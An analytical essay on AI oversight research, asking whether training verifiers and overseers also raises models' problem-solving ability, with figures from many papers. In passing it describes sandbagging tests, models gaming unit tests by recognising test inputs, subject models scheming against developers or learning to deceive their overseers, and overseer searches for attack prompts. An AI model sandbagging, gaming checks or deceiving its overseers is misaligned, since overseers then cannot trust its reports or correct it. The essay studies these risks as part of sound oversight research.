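*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compared scoring heads with two verifiers that answer in text. The first replies "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct, and its score is the probability of "Yes". It did about as well as a scoring head, or slightly better. The second writes out a check of each step before its verdict, and the researchers averaged its score over 32 such checks. It did clearly better on hard problems, and after training only on grade-school mathematics, it matched the scoring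 head's best-of-32 result on MATH with only 5 solutions to choose from.

On easier problems, the scoring head performed almost as well as the reasoning verifier. For elementary mathematics questions from MMLU, choosing answers with a scoring head raised accuracy from 80.1% to 90.6%, compared with 91.1% for the reasoning verifier. For college mathematics, the scoring head raised accuracy from 47.6% to 53.0% and the reasoning verifier raised it to 56.1%, so the scoring head achieved about 64% of the verifier's gain.

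Training a model to write out its checks partly trains it to write solutions, which is a problem for neutrality. In one of the paper's examples, a math problem includes a bundle of two services that cost $10 each before a 20% discount. The scoring head gave a score of 0.999 to a wrong solution that priced the bundle at $8. The reasoning verifier rejected that solution, and its written check included the correct calculation, $20 × 0.8 = $16.

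Zhang and colleagues in fact trained their verifiers on both tasks by default, with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{verify}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{solve}}$$

where *L*<sub>verify</sub> measures how badly the model predicts the checks and verdicts, *L*<sub>solve</sub> how badly it predicts correct solutions, and λ sets the balance. Including solutions improved verification on every task, although too many of them made it worse. The benefit also ran the other way. When the researchers added written checks to a generator's training data, it solved more problems in at least one of *N* attempts than a generator trained on solutions alone.

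A developer who wants neutrality can set λ to zero, which removes the direct practice at solving but lowers verification accuracy somewhat. The experiments don't show how this affects the model's own answers, because every generator in the comparison also trained on solutions.

A compromise between a single number and a full explanation is to label each step as correct or incorrect without explaining the label. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model to do this and another to explain each label before giving it. To get training labels without an answer key, they had a larger model check every solution 16 times and took a majority vote on each step. The table shows how well the two verifiers found the first error in a solution, and how accurate a 7-billion-parameter generator became after training on their verdicts.

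| Verifier's output | Finding the first error (F1) | Generator's accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A label for each step | 67.5 | 44.1 |
| An explanation and a label for each step | 65.7 | 47.4 |

F1 here combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones. The generator started at 34.5%, and rewards from an answer key raised it to 43.9%. The terser verifier, which gave labels instead of explanations, was slightly better at finding errors and improved the generator less. The generator still gained 9.6 points, which is far from neutral in use.

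It isn't clear why explanations helped in *Generative Verifiers* and not here. Perhaps labeling every step already makes a model examine the solution piece by piece. Unlike a single score, step labels also show a person where to look, though the person still has to work out what went wrong.

### Verdicts or critiques, and who writes them

A critique reveals more of a solution than a verdict does. The largest gains in problem-solving so far came from training on critiques by a stronger model, and shortening the critiques does little to prevent these gains. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang and colleagues trained a model on critiques about as long as ordinary solutions. It averaged 55.2%, compared with 57.1% after training on the full set of critiques and 50.4% after training to imitate solutions.

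Using fewer problems doesn't prevent the gain in generation either. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on critiques of attempts at one problem, its average accuracy rose from 32.2% to 42.2%. Training it on solutions to that problem instead resulted in an average accuracy of 22.9%.

Base models can be hard to train by rewarding correct verdicts alone. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that base models asked to judge a solution often repeated the instructions or copied out the solution instead. Those responses contained no verdict to reward, so the researchers first fine-tuned the models on written critiques and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. The first stage may be unnecessary for assistant models, since those in *Learning to Self-Verify* learned from rewarded verdicts alone.

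Yang and colleagues also found that when the labels were unbalanced, with about 75% of the solutions wrong, the verifier soon learned to call nearly every solution false.

The critiques came from a small assistant model that was given the official solution, and were kept if their verdicts matched the answer key. This removes the need for a stronger teacher, but the official solution can leak into the training data. In one example, the task is to find the fewest games needed in a 16-team football championship so that among any three teams, two have already met. The critique rejects the answer 65, but it also shows the subtraction 120 − 64 and states the correct answer, 56. A correct verdict also doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. In samples of 30 critiques, manual checks found only 77% to 80% accurate.

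Imitating critiques also did surprisingly little for verification. Yang and colleagues drew 16 solutions to each problem and weighted the vote among them by a verifier's scores. They tried the Qwen2.5-Math-7B model from *Critique Fine-Tuning*, which had gained 19 points at solving problems by learning GPT-4o's critiques. With the larger of two generators, the vote weighted by its scores reached 61.7%, no better than an unweighted vote (61.8%). Using their own verifier, the weighted vote reached 62.2% after the verifier imitated critiques and 63.0% after it was trained on verdicts. With the smaller generator, imitation gave no improvement over the unweighted vote, while training on verdicts added 2.7 points.

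That is close to the worst possible result for an overseer, because the critiques improved generation, which the developer wanted to hold still, and hardly improved verification. It would make more sense to use just enough critiques to teach the format and then switch to rewarding correct verdicts. The number of critiques needed is unknown.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang and colleagues had three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model critique and correct answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The original model lowered accuracy from 23.3% to 20.0%. A version trained on its own critiques raised it to 33.3%, and one trained on critiques by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 raised it to 40.0%. So a better teacher can produce a better critic, although the two trained versions differed by only two problems.

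All three versions started from 23.3%, but it isn't safe to conclude that learning from DeepSeek-R1 left the model's first attempts unchanged, because all three could equally have been correcting the same set of first attempts.

### A small specialist or a frontier model

If a small model's own answers improve, they are still far worse than what other models can already produce, so the gain matters less. Training can also make up for a verifier's small size. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers with 2 to 9 billion parameters that chose better solutions than Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model they prompted to act as a judge. Rahman and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter verifier was better at finding errors than GPT-4o.

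Steinhardt's main example is a small model that explains neurons. A neuron is a single unit in a network, and its activation varies with the text the network is reading. An explainer describes in a short phrase what makes a neuron active. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported an early attempt with prompted models. Explanations scored higher when the explainer had greater general capability, but even GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's.

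Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, trained an explainer instead:

1. A program collects the passages on which a neuron is most active.
2. A model proposes many descriptions, such as "technical terms related to reinforcement learning".
3. A second model, the simulator, reads each description and predicts the neuron's activation on new passages. The description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations.
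4. The researchers fine-tune an explainer on the best-scoring descriptions.

They first did this with GPT-4o-mini, choosing the best of 50 descriptions for each neuron. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini's best descriptions of 8,000 neurons, and it scored slightly higher than its teacher. On 100 neurons, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini's descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for those of a human expert who could revise each description to raise its score.

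Steinhardt says the Llama explainer outperformed GPT-4 and calls this direct evidence that oversight can be decoupled from general capability. The published comparison is with GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model. The result still shows that a small model can beat a larger general one at a narrow oversight skill.

Choi and colleagues did not report how training affected the small explainer model's other abilities. In the notation used earlier for scores across models, the explainer has a high task-specific skill *v* and a modest general ability *C*, but finding out whether training changed *C* or the generation skill *g* would require ordinary benchmarks before and after. A large gain seems unlikely, because short phrases about highlighted words contain little that would help with other problems. The explainer also learned from a larger general model's descriptions, so it is weak evidence that overseers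 can improve without general models improving first.

A commenter on Steinhardt's post asked whether the explainer had learned to write descriptions that sound good to the model scoring them. Steinhardt replied that the score depends on predicting real activations, not on a judge's opinion, but added that the explainer was probably exploiting the simulator to some extent. When Choi and colleagues rescored the descriptions with a simulator they had not fine-tuned, the automated ones still scored higher, 0.38 to 0.34.

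Small overseers may not be enough for harder tasks. In Engels' model of oversight as a game, skill at oversight rises with general capability over a wide range, though the model leaves out specialised training. Transluce planned to use overseers with 1 to 8 billion parameters in its first tests and about 100 billion later, and by September 2026 it had reached 1.1 trillion. Steinhardt reported scaling laws, which relate performance to the resources used in training, for hard tasks such as finding inputs that trigger a behaviour. If those tasks need models that large, a developer can't limit the risk by keeping the overseer small.

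### Checking something other than mathematics

Checking a proof takes much the same mathematics as writing one. But many oversight questions are about how a particular model behaves, such as whether it ran the code it reported running, or whether it would answer differently if the user seemed to want another answer. An overseer could learn a lot about one model's behavior without learning any mathematics.

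Steinhardt argues that these questions also suit large-scale training because most of them are "self-verifiable", meaning that the answer is hard to find but comparatively easy to confirm. Transluce had already trained models to write prompts that bring out unwanted behaviour in another model, with a judge model confirming each case. The searches covered more than 40 million tokens and found hallucinations, anger at users and replies that reinforced delusions. Explanations can be self-verifiable too. If someone claims that one feature of a prompt causes a behaviour, an experimenter can change that feature and see whether the behaviour changes.

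But when prompts that bring out dangerous behaviour are hard to find and easy to confirm, the overseer has to search for them, generating prompts for the judge to verify. The training therefore improves generation in a narrow domain and relies on easy verification to supply the reward. Neutrality in the weights can then only mean that the model gets no better at generation outside that domain. Gains within the domain are not harmless either, since a prompt that reliably brings out dangerous behaviour is also an attack.

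### Training an overseer on the results of experiments

The plan Transluce published in July 2026 extends this approach to nearly every question an overseer might face. It expresses each question as a Python program that runs an experiment on a "subject model". The program changes something, such as the prompt, the internal activations or the weights, and records what happens.

For example, to test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by a model), the program generates tasks that fit a description, such as "moderately difficult coding tasks". It gives them to the subject model with and without a label announcing a safety evaluation. A judge model rates the answers from 0 to 10, and the program records whether the label lowered the average rating by more than 1.5 points.

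The record lists the result before the description of the tasks. A model that learns to predict the record one token at a time therefore has to infer from a drop in quality what kind of task would cause the drop, which is what someone worried about sandbagging wants to know.

Transluce proposes to draw about ten experiments from each of 10,000 research papers and run each of the resulting 100,000 programs on about 10,000 inputs. This would yield a billion records and roughly a trillion tokens. Transluce argues that such data can never be wrong because it comes from running the code. Each record does accurately report what the program output, but if that output depends on a judge model's rating, the overseer will also learn to predict the judge's mistakes.

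Predicting records would not be enough to find rare behaviours, so the next stage is RLVR. The overseer proposes a distribution *q* over prompts *x* and responses *y*, and earns the reward

$$R(q) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\log P_0(x) + \log P_S(y \mid x) - \log q(x,y) + \lambda\, \text{Judge}(x,y)\big]$$

The first term favours natural prompts, and the second favours responses the subject model would actually give. The third rewards variety, so that the overseer doesn't keep submitting the same trick. The last, weighted by λ, rewards cases in which the judge finds the behaviour.

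Transluce illustrates this with an invented run in which the overseer looks for prompts that make a model switch languages without being asked. The judge gives prompts that explicitly request two languages 0.09 out of 1, because a requested switch isn't spontaneous. Questions that contain a foreign phrase score 0.44, and a broader family of such prompts scores 0.66. Between rounds, the overseer works out why the last attempt failed and forms a new hypothesis. That is a fairly general research skill, and training that rewards it could improve it on other tasks.

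There are other reasons to expect some spillover. The overseer would learn to read and write Python experiments, and to predict how fine-tuning data or edits to activations change a model. These skills are also useful for building models. Transluce also relies on transfer between oversight tasks, and one of its milestones is that training on about 100 tasks should help with each of them. Such transfer is unlikely to be limited to oversight tasks.

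The plan uses low-rank adapters and a penalty for drifting from earlier weights only in the final stage, to protect the oversight skills already learned. None of its milestones measures general ability. Moving from mathematics to experiments on models probably reduces the overlap with mathematical ability but adds an overlap with AI research. Whether that is an improvement depends on which capability the developer most wants to keep from increasing.

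### Objections and Steinhardt's replies

One commenter on Steinhardt's case for decoupling asked how to train overseers on tasks where nobody can easily confirm the answer, such as detecting sandbagging on safety research or cheating subtle enough to fool expert programmers. Steinhardt appealed to compositionality, arguing that complicated properties should reduce to simpler concepts that people can verify one at a time, and that a good enough assistant could understand both the parts and how they fit together. The argument is weakest on this last point, because a reviewer can confirm that every function in a program does what it should and still miss a flaw in how two of them interact. The training would therefore need reliable labels for combinations too.

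The same commenter asked how well oversight tools would keep working if developers trained models against them, and suggested that this might be safe with some tools but not others. Steinhardt agreed with most of this, and questioned whether people should align models by training on human feedback in the long run. Understanding how training data leads to behaviour might be a better approach.

Steinhardt hoped that a sufficiently powerful overseer would catch a subject model that was scheming against its developers. He also argued that the overseer could be much smaller than a frontier system, and so less likely to develop strange properties itself. The second argument is harder to rely on now that Transluce trains overseers with a trillion parameters.

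The commenter replied that a subject model could still learn to deceive its overseer as it became more capable, even if the overseer was superhuman at grading its outputs. The commenter added that if developers use an overseer only for audits, the subject model learns less about how to fool it, but the overseer is also less useful. Audit-only use also helps with neutrality, because verdicts kept out of training can't serve as a reward for a generator. But developers will act on what an audit finds, and if they fix a training task that was rewarding cheating, the next model may well be more capable as well as better behaved.

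## How a verifier is turned into better answers

A verifier can make other models better at solving problems even if training it did not raise its own general capability. Anyone who can run it alongside a generator can use it to choose among the generator's answers, to tell the generator what to fix, or to train the generator. When a verifier chooses answers to hard problems, the gain depends mostly on how often it accepts wrong answers.

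### Sampling until the verifier accepts an answer

Suppose a generator solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, and a perfect verifier checks every answer. If the generator keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer, it needs 1/*p* tries on average, or 100 if *p* is 1%. The accepted answer is always right, even if neither model can reliably solve the problem alone.

An imperfect verifier accepts a share *a* of right answers and a share *b* of wrong ones. On each try, it accepts a right answer with probability *pa*, accepts a wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)*b*, or rejects the answer, in which case the generator tries again. If *r* is the probability of rejection, the chance that the first accepted answer is right is

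$$pa\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{pa}{1-r} = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

The table applies this to a problem that the generator solves 1% of the time.

| Right answers accepted (*a*) | Wrong answers accepted (*b*) | Accuracy of the accepted answer | Average number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| 90% | 10% | 8% | 9 |
| 100% | 10% | 9% | 9 |
| 90% | 1% | 48% | 53 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 100 |
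| 45% | 0.1% | 82% | 182 |

The verifier in the second row has a balanced accuracy of 90%, yet more than nine in ten of the answers it accepts are wrong, because wrong answers outnumber right ones by 99 to 1. Training it to accept every right answer would raise the share of accepted answers that are right by less than a percentage point, whereas training it to accept only 0.1% of wrong answers would raise that share to 90%. The verifier in the last row has a balanced accuracy of only 72%, but it improves accuracy on this problem far more with about 180 samples.

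*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that model judges often accept wrong solutions, while rule-based checkers often reject right answers written in an unexpected form. A newly trained overseer probably resembles the judges, so it may do little to improve answers to hard problems. But its developer will want to reduce false acceptances, since each one lets flawed work through review, and reducing them also makes the overseer more useful for selecting answers.

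False acceptances matter less with few samples. Iyengar shows that after *N* samples, false acceptances can lower the success rate by at most *N* × *b*. For the verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 0.1% of wrong ones, that is at most one point after ten samples, while those samples raise the success rate from 1% to 8.6%.

### The limit in practice

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on two sets of programming problems. They used ordinary unit tests as the verifier and counted a program as correct only if it passed a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models' programs were more likely to pass the ordinary tests and fail the hidden ones. For several models, even the programs that passed the ordinary tests were correct less often than a single unchecked answer from GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling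 with those tests could let these models match GPT-4o's single-answer accuracy.

The paper's figures for Llama 3.1 8B show why. The model was right 87% of the time on the easier 58% of problems and 13% of the time on the rest. The tests accepted every correct program and about a quarter of the wrong ones. By the formula above, unlimited sampling gives 96% accuracy on the easier problems but only 37% on the harder ones. The average rises from 56% to 72% and cannot go higher without better tests.

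Stroebl and colleagues also counted the harm from wrong programs that pass. If accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the best policy for all four models they plotted was to stop after at most five attempts. Easy problems are usually solved by then, and the programs accepted later come mainly from problems where wrong programs are common. A verifier may therefore help much less where mistakes are very harmful than its benchmark results suggest.

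### Choosing among answers

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues reported that using a verifier to select answers gave a gain equal to a 30-fold increase in model size, with a verifier no larger than the generator. Verifiers did not help when training data was scarce, probably because they memorised right answers before learning to recognise sound reasoning. With enough data, even verifiers much smaller than the generator worked well. The researchers suspected that these verifiers relied on fairly coarse cues, so a verifier may not need to be able to solve a problem to help another model solve it.

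Cobbe and colleagues took a vote among the highest-scoring solutions, which reduced the risk that a single wrong solution with an unusually high score would decide the final answer. Voting worked best among the top three to five of 100 solutions and about the top 30 of 3,200.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver from 33 existing open reward models and judges. On average across the same four benchmarks as before, it chose a right answer 87.7% of the time, about the same as OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini achieved with a single answer (86.7%). Simpler ways of using reward models did much worse. The reward model with the best public ranking chose a right answer 72.7% of the time, and a plain average of ten reward models' scores did so 69.1% of the time, barely better than taking the generator's first answer.

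Weaver needs labels for only about 1% of the questions to estimate each verifier's accuracy. If two verifiers make independent mistakes, how often they agree depends on how accurate each one is, so comparing every pair over many answers gives a set of equations for the verifiers' acceptance rates. Weaver solves these equations approximately, using the labels to estimate how common right answers are and to set thresholds.

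Combining independent verifiers is powerful because each acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *a*/*b*:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{all accept})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{all accept})} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a_1}{b_1} \times \frac{a_2}{b_2} \times \dots$$

For the 1% problem, one verifier with *a* = 90% and *b* = 10% gives 8% accuracy. If verifiers make independent errors, requiring two of them to accept an answer raises accuracy to 45%, and requiring three raises it to 88%. Real verifiers make many of the same mistakes, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional one helped less. Still, an overseer that adds little by itself could add a lot to a system that already has other checks, so testing it alone can understate its effect.

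Weaver worked less well when right answers were rare. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator and smaller verifiers, it picked a right answer 70.0% of the time, although at least one of the 100 answers was right 97.4% of the time. It also did poorly on a set of olympiad-style problems, most of which the generator solved in less than 10% of attempts.

### Telling the generator what to fix

A generator can use a critique to repair an answer instead of starting again. Wu and Raghunathan (2026) trained a verifier for this purpose in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*. The generator writes a solution, and the verifier returns a verdict with written feedback. If the verifier rejects the solution, the generator revises it and the verifier checks it again. In the mathematics tests, this could continue for up to 20 rounds.

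An answer key can show a verifier that a solution is wrong, but not where the mistake is. Wu and Raghunathan's method relies on the fact that a model often can't find a flaw by itself but can find it by comparing the attempt with a correct solution. They gave one model two roles. The teacher sees the problem, the attempt and a reference solution, while the student sees only the problem and the attempt. The student writes feedback, and training pulls its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. A second term rewards correct verdicts, so the full loss is

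$$L = L_{\text{imitate teacher}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{verdict}}$$

where λ sets the balance. The method needs reference solutions for training, but no critiques from people or a stronger model, and the finished verifier works without references.

Qwen3-8B served as both generator and verifier. The researchers tested it on about 150 "Hard" mathematics problems, which it had solved in fewer than 20% of 32 tries, and about 150 "Hardest" problems, which it had never solved. They first kept the generator's weights fixed. On the Hard problems, final accuracy was 20.6% with an untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. On the Hardest problems, it was 5.5% with the trained verifier. Qwen3-32B, a generator four times larger, scored 17.8% and 2.7% respectively without a verifier.

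The gains on science questions were larger:

| System | Hardest questions (%) | Hard questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verifier | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained verifier | 21.0 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, no verifier | 8.9 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, no verifier | 8.0 | 23.6 |

The comparison with larger models favors the small model, which could revise its answers repeatedly. But the first three rows use the same generator, so they show directly that training a verifier can lead to better answers when the verifier is used.

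Part of the gain came from the written feedback. A verifier trained only to give correct verdicts helped marginally. In another test on the Hard problems, the researchers replaced all verdicts with ground truth. Adding an untrained model's feedback then raised accuracy by 5.2 points, and using a trained model's feedback instead raised it by another 3.2. An overseer that returns only a verdict would therefore help a generator less than one that also gives written feedback.

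After training, a verifier with 4 billion parameters raised the 8-billion-parameter generator's score on the Hard problems to 26.4%, almost as high as with the larger verifier.

### Training the generator

Wu and Raghunathan then trained the generator inside the loop. They started with a version of Qwen3-8B that had already been trained with RLVR until it stopped improving. The model wrote a solution, revised it using feedback from the trained verifier, and received a reward if its final answer matched the answer key. The verifier's weights stayed fixed.

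This training improved the generator's first attempts, even when no verifier was present. First-attempt accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the Hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the Hardest. The same amount of additional RLVR without feedback gave no improvement. The improvement from training with feedback is surprising because the generator could have earned its reward by writing poor first attempts and fixing them later.

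A further comparison shows how much of this came from the trained verifier. The table gives accuracy averaged over the two sets of problems.

| How the generator trained | First attempt (%) | After 20 rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR alone | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| Continuing from the first half of a reference solution | 29.1 | 38.5 |
| In the loop, with its own feedback | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| In the loop, with the trained verifier's feedback | 31.2 | 43.3 |

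The generator gained 7.5 points on first attempts, and 6.1 of those came from practice at revising with its own feedback. The trained verifier added the other 1.4, though it added 3.9 by the twentieth round of revision. So the experiment is strong evidence that training with feedback improves a generator's unaided answers, but weaker evidence that the feedback has to come from a trained verifier. The experiment also covers only one round of training on one small model.

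A verifier can also supply the reward itself, replacing the answer key. The effect of its errors is then different. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses GRPO with a verifier that makes random mistakes, and finds that the average difference in advantage between right and wrong answers is

$$\frac{a-b}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training favours right answers whenever *a* exceeds *b*, and favours wrong ones if *b* is larger. Selection depends on the ratio *a*/*b*, which can be too low to be useful on hard problems even when the difference *a* − *b* is large.

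*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) corrupted the unit-test rewards used in training at various rates, and its results fit this analysis. When the reward rejected 5% of right answers, raising the share of wrong answers it accepted from 5% to 30% did no visible damage. The best test score was 0.892 at the lower rate and 0.905 at the higher one. If the same two verifiers selected answers to the 1% problem, the change would cut accuracy from 16% to 3%. With both error rates at 50%, the reward carried no information about correctness, yet the best score was still 0.781. Accurate rewards therefore played a modest role in this experiment, which used one random seed.

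Real verifiers make systematic mistakes, and a generator can learn to produce the wrong answers they accept. Gupta and Joshi cite earlier work showing that training eventually over-optimises a learned reward in this way. Before that point, a lenient verifier may still improve the generator, which makes selection more effective. If training raises *p* from 1% to 10%, selection using the verifier with *a* = 90% and *b* = 10% gives 50% accuracy instead of 8%.

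The selection formula does apply to fine-tuning on accepted answers, including when a model filters its own training data, and it gives the share of training examples that are correct.

### Why verification is worth more as compute grows

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a model to use a budget of *H* tokens per problem. A verifier-free method trains the model to imitate *n* correct solutions from an expert. A verifier-based method trains a verifier on *n* of the model's own solutions, labelled for correctness, and then trains the model to score well with that verifier. The model earns one point for every token left in its budget once it has reached the right answer, so faster solutions score higher.

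The theorem has three main conditions:

- **Varied solutions.** The original model's solutions to a problem differ widely in how many tokens they take. The paper calls this heterogeneity.
- **A fair chance of a good solution.** On each problem, the model has at least some fixed probability of writing a solution that scores well above its own average. The paper calls this anti-concentration.
- **Enough data.** The number of training examples *n* grows at least in proportion to *H*.

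The benchmark for both methods is the best expert whose solutions stay statistically close to the original model's. In the worst case, a verifier-free method falls short of that expert by an amount that grows as *H*/√*n*. The verifier-based method falls short by at most about *H*/*n*, ignoring constants and logarithms. If *n* and *H* are both 10,000, these quantities are 100 and 1. If both rise to 40,000, the first doubles to 200 and the second stays at 1. The advantage of verification therefore grows as √*H* when *n* rises in proportion to *H*.

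Imitation works poorly because the expert's solutions vary so much and some of the training goes into copying slow ones. Labels let training favour the better solutions the model can already write. The proof does not assume that verification is easier than generation.

In experiments with 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models on MATH, best-of-N with a trained verifier needed about an eighth as many tokens as imitation to reach the same accuracy. It scored 4.7 points higher than imitation on the problems with the most varied solutions, but 2.1 points lower on those with the least varied.

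This result is about the value of having any signal of correctness, including an answer key. A new overseer adds little of that value where developers already have unit tests or a proof checker. It adds more on problems where nobody has an easy way to recognise a right answer, which is also where people most need oversight.

### Which oversight skills convert

A verifier improves answers directly if a program can run it on many candidate answers and keep the ones it rates highest. Verifiers for mathematics, code and factual claims meet this condition. A verifier for research plans also meets it if the overseer's preferences predict which plans succeed.

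An explanation of what a neuron responds to does not rank answers, so a researcher who wants to use it to improve a generator has to work out what it implies, change the model or its training data, and test the result. This may still be valuable, but each improvement takes separate work, and many explanations will suggest no improvement.

Searching for a model's failures falls in between. A prompt that makes a coding assistant insert malware doesn't help the assistant solve any programming problem, but a developer can collect such prompts and train against them. That training mostly makes the model safer if the failures are harmful behaviours, but it makes the model more capable if they are ordinary mistakes, such as a type of bug the assistant often writes.

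Checking a model's conduct can directly improve the accuracy of the answers that are accepted. Suppose unit tests accept 90% of right programs and 10% of wrong ones, and nine-tenths of the wrong programs that pass do so by cheating, for example by recognising the test inputs. An overseer that catches all the cheating, with no false alarms, cuts false acceptances from 10% to 1%, even though it can't tell whether an honest program is correct. On a problem where only 1% of the programs are right, this raises the accuracy of accepted programs from 8% to 48%. An overseer for conduct therefore comes closer to leaving capability unchanged only where cheating is rare or where nobody is selecting answers.

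### Restricting how people use the verifier

A developer could reply that a verifier doesn't improve a generator by itself. Someone has to want better answers, connect the two and pay for the samples. If the developer keeps the verifier's weights private and allows it to be used only for oversight, its potential to improve generators may never matter.

Limiting use of a verifier can make selection much less effective. An auditor checking one piece of work needs one verdict, but someone selecting answers with the best realistic verifier in the first table needs about 100 verdicts per problem to reach 90% accuracy. With a cap of ten verdicts per problem, that person would reach only 8.6%. This is still more than eight times the generator's own success rate, and a user could evade the cap by rewording the problem.

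A more serious difficulty is that a user who collects enough verdicts may be able to build a copy of the verifier that the developer doesn't control. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with only 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined scores, and it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. They tested it on held-out questions from the same benchmarks, so it might do worse on new kinds of problem. Limiting total use, and not just verdicts per problem, would make copying harder.

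Withdrawing access to the verifier also can't undo training that has already happened. In Wu and Raghunathan's experiment, the generator continued to produce better first attempts after the verifier was gone. A short lapse in enforcing the rules could therefore have a lasting effect, even if the developer later enforces them perfectly.

Restrictions work best against outsiders. A company that trains both overseers and frontier generators has the access, the computing power and a commercial reason to use the overseers to train the generators. Neutrality in use then depends on the company's own rules about what may enter training, and on whether outsiders can confirm that it follows them.

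## Testing a claim that oversight training left capability unchanged

Developers who say oversight training left a model's problem-solving unchanged usually cite two benchmark scores about a point apart. Scores that close can mean that ability stayed the same or that the test was too small to detect a change. To distinguish between these, developers need a test they planned before training.

Companies that compress models to save memory make a similar claim when they say compression barely reduced accuracy. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 such claims from papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. None came with a limit, set in advance, on how large a difference would still count as equivalent, or with the question-by-question results a reader would need to check the claim.

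### Fix the largest gain that counts as neutral

No test can show that a gain is exactly zero, so the developer first has to choose a margin, the largest gain that would still count as neutral. One way to choose it is to estimate how much the same compute would raise capability if it were used for generation training. If generation training would add 10 points, a margin of 2 points would allow oversight training to add at most a fifth of that.

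A 2-point gain is small on problems the model solves 40% of the time, but it doubles the success rate on problems the model solves 2% of the time. Hard problems therefore need a separate, tighter margin. Pass@k does too, because it can rise while pass@1 stays level.

The developer should record the margins, benchmarks, prompts and grading program before training, because someone who picks the margins after seeing the results can make them wide enough to pass.

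### Measure the untrained model in the same way

The results should list the untrained model separately, tested with the same prompts, token limit, number of answers per problem and grading program as the trained model. Small differences in grading can change scores more than training does. In one of Singh's tests, changing only the rule for extracting the final answer raised a model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% on identical output.

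Training can seem to add ability when it only teaches the format, as Wu and colleagues found with chat templates, so using the same prompt for both versions may not be enough. The developer should also try several prompts on separate problems, pick the best one for each version, and compare the versions using those prompts.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two checks on the measurement, both from earlier work on running models faster. In the first, researchers compare two samples of answers from the same model, so any apparent change must be noise or a fault in the procedure. In the second, they make a change with a known effect and confirm that the procedure detects it.

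### Test verification and generation in several subjects

Training that taught the model nothing would also leave its general capability unchanged, so the developer has to show that verification improved too. Generation and verification both need testing in the subject of the training and in subjects further away. For an overseer trained to check mathematical proofs, the subjects might be mathematics, programming and history.

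A benchmark's label is a poor guide to how far it is from the oversight training. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked them. The rankings from benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as those from two benchmarks for the same capability. In some cases, a shared format affected this agreement more than a shared subject did. A developer should therefore choose distant subjects by what the questions require, and mix multiple-choice questions with ones that need a written answer.

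Averaging over subjects can hide a gain in one of them, so it is safer to require the model to pass in every subject. But this makes a model whose capability did not change more likely to fail. If such a model has an 80% chance of passing in each of five subjects, and the results are independent, it has only a 33% chance of passing in all five.

### Test the model alone, as a verifier and after more training

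To test neutrality in the weights, the developer first measures the model's pass@1 and pass@k without a verifier. Neutrality in use needs a best-of-N test, in which the developer saves a set of answers from an untrained generator, has the untrained and the trained verifier each choose among them, and compares the accuracy of their choices. Because both verifiers choose from the same answers, any difference in accuracy comes from the verifier. The developer should repeat the test with other generators, including weaker ones.

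The two measurements can give quite different results. In *Learning to Self-Verify*, verification training raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's majority-vote accuracy by about 2 points. When Chen and colleagues also counted the model's own verdicts in the vote, training raised accuracy from 22.2% to 26.6%, more than twice the gain. The trained model supplied both the answers and the verdicts, so these figures don't show how much each contributed.

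The third measurement looks for gains that appear only after further training. Mao and colleagues give a striking example, in which two saved versions of an OLMo model each solved 3.5% of newly generated arithmetic problems. After the same RL with correct rewards, the best run from one version reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%. Mao and colleagues call what a model can attain with a given training budget its reachability. If *R*<sub>B</sub>(θ) is the accuracy that weights θ reach after *B* steps of generation training, the latent gain from oversight training is

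$$R_B(\theta_{\text{after}}) - R_B(\theta_{\text{before}})$$

Nobody can try every training method, so the developer chooses one and runs it several times from each starting point. The result matters most if the developer plans to publish the weights, because outsiders could then do the further training themselves.

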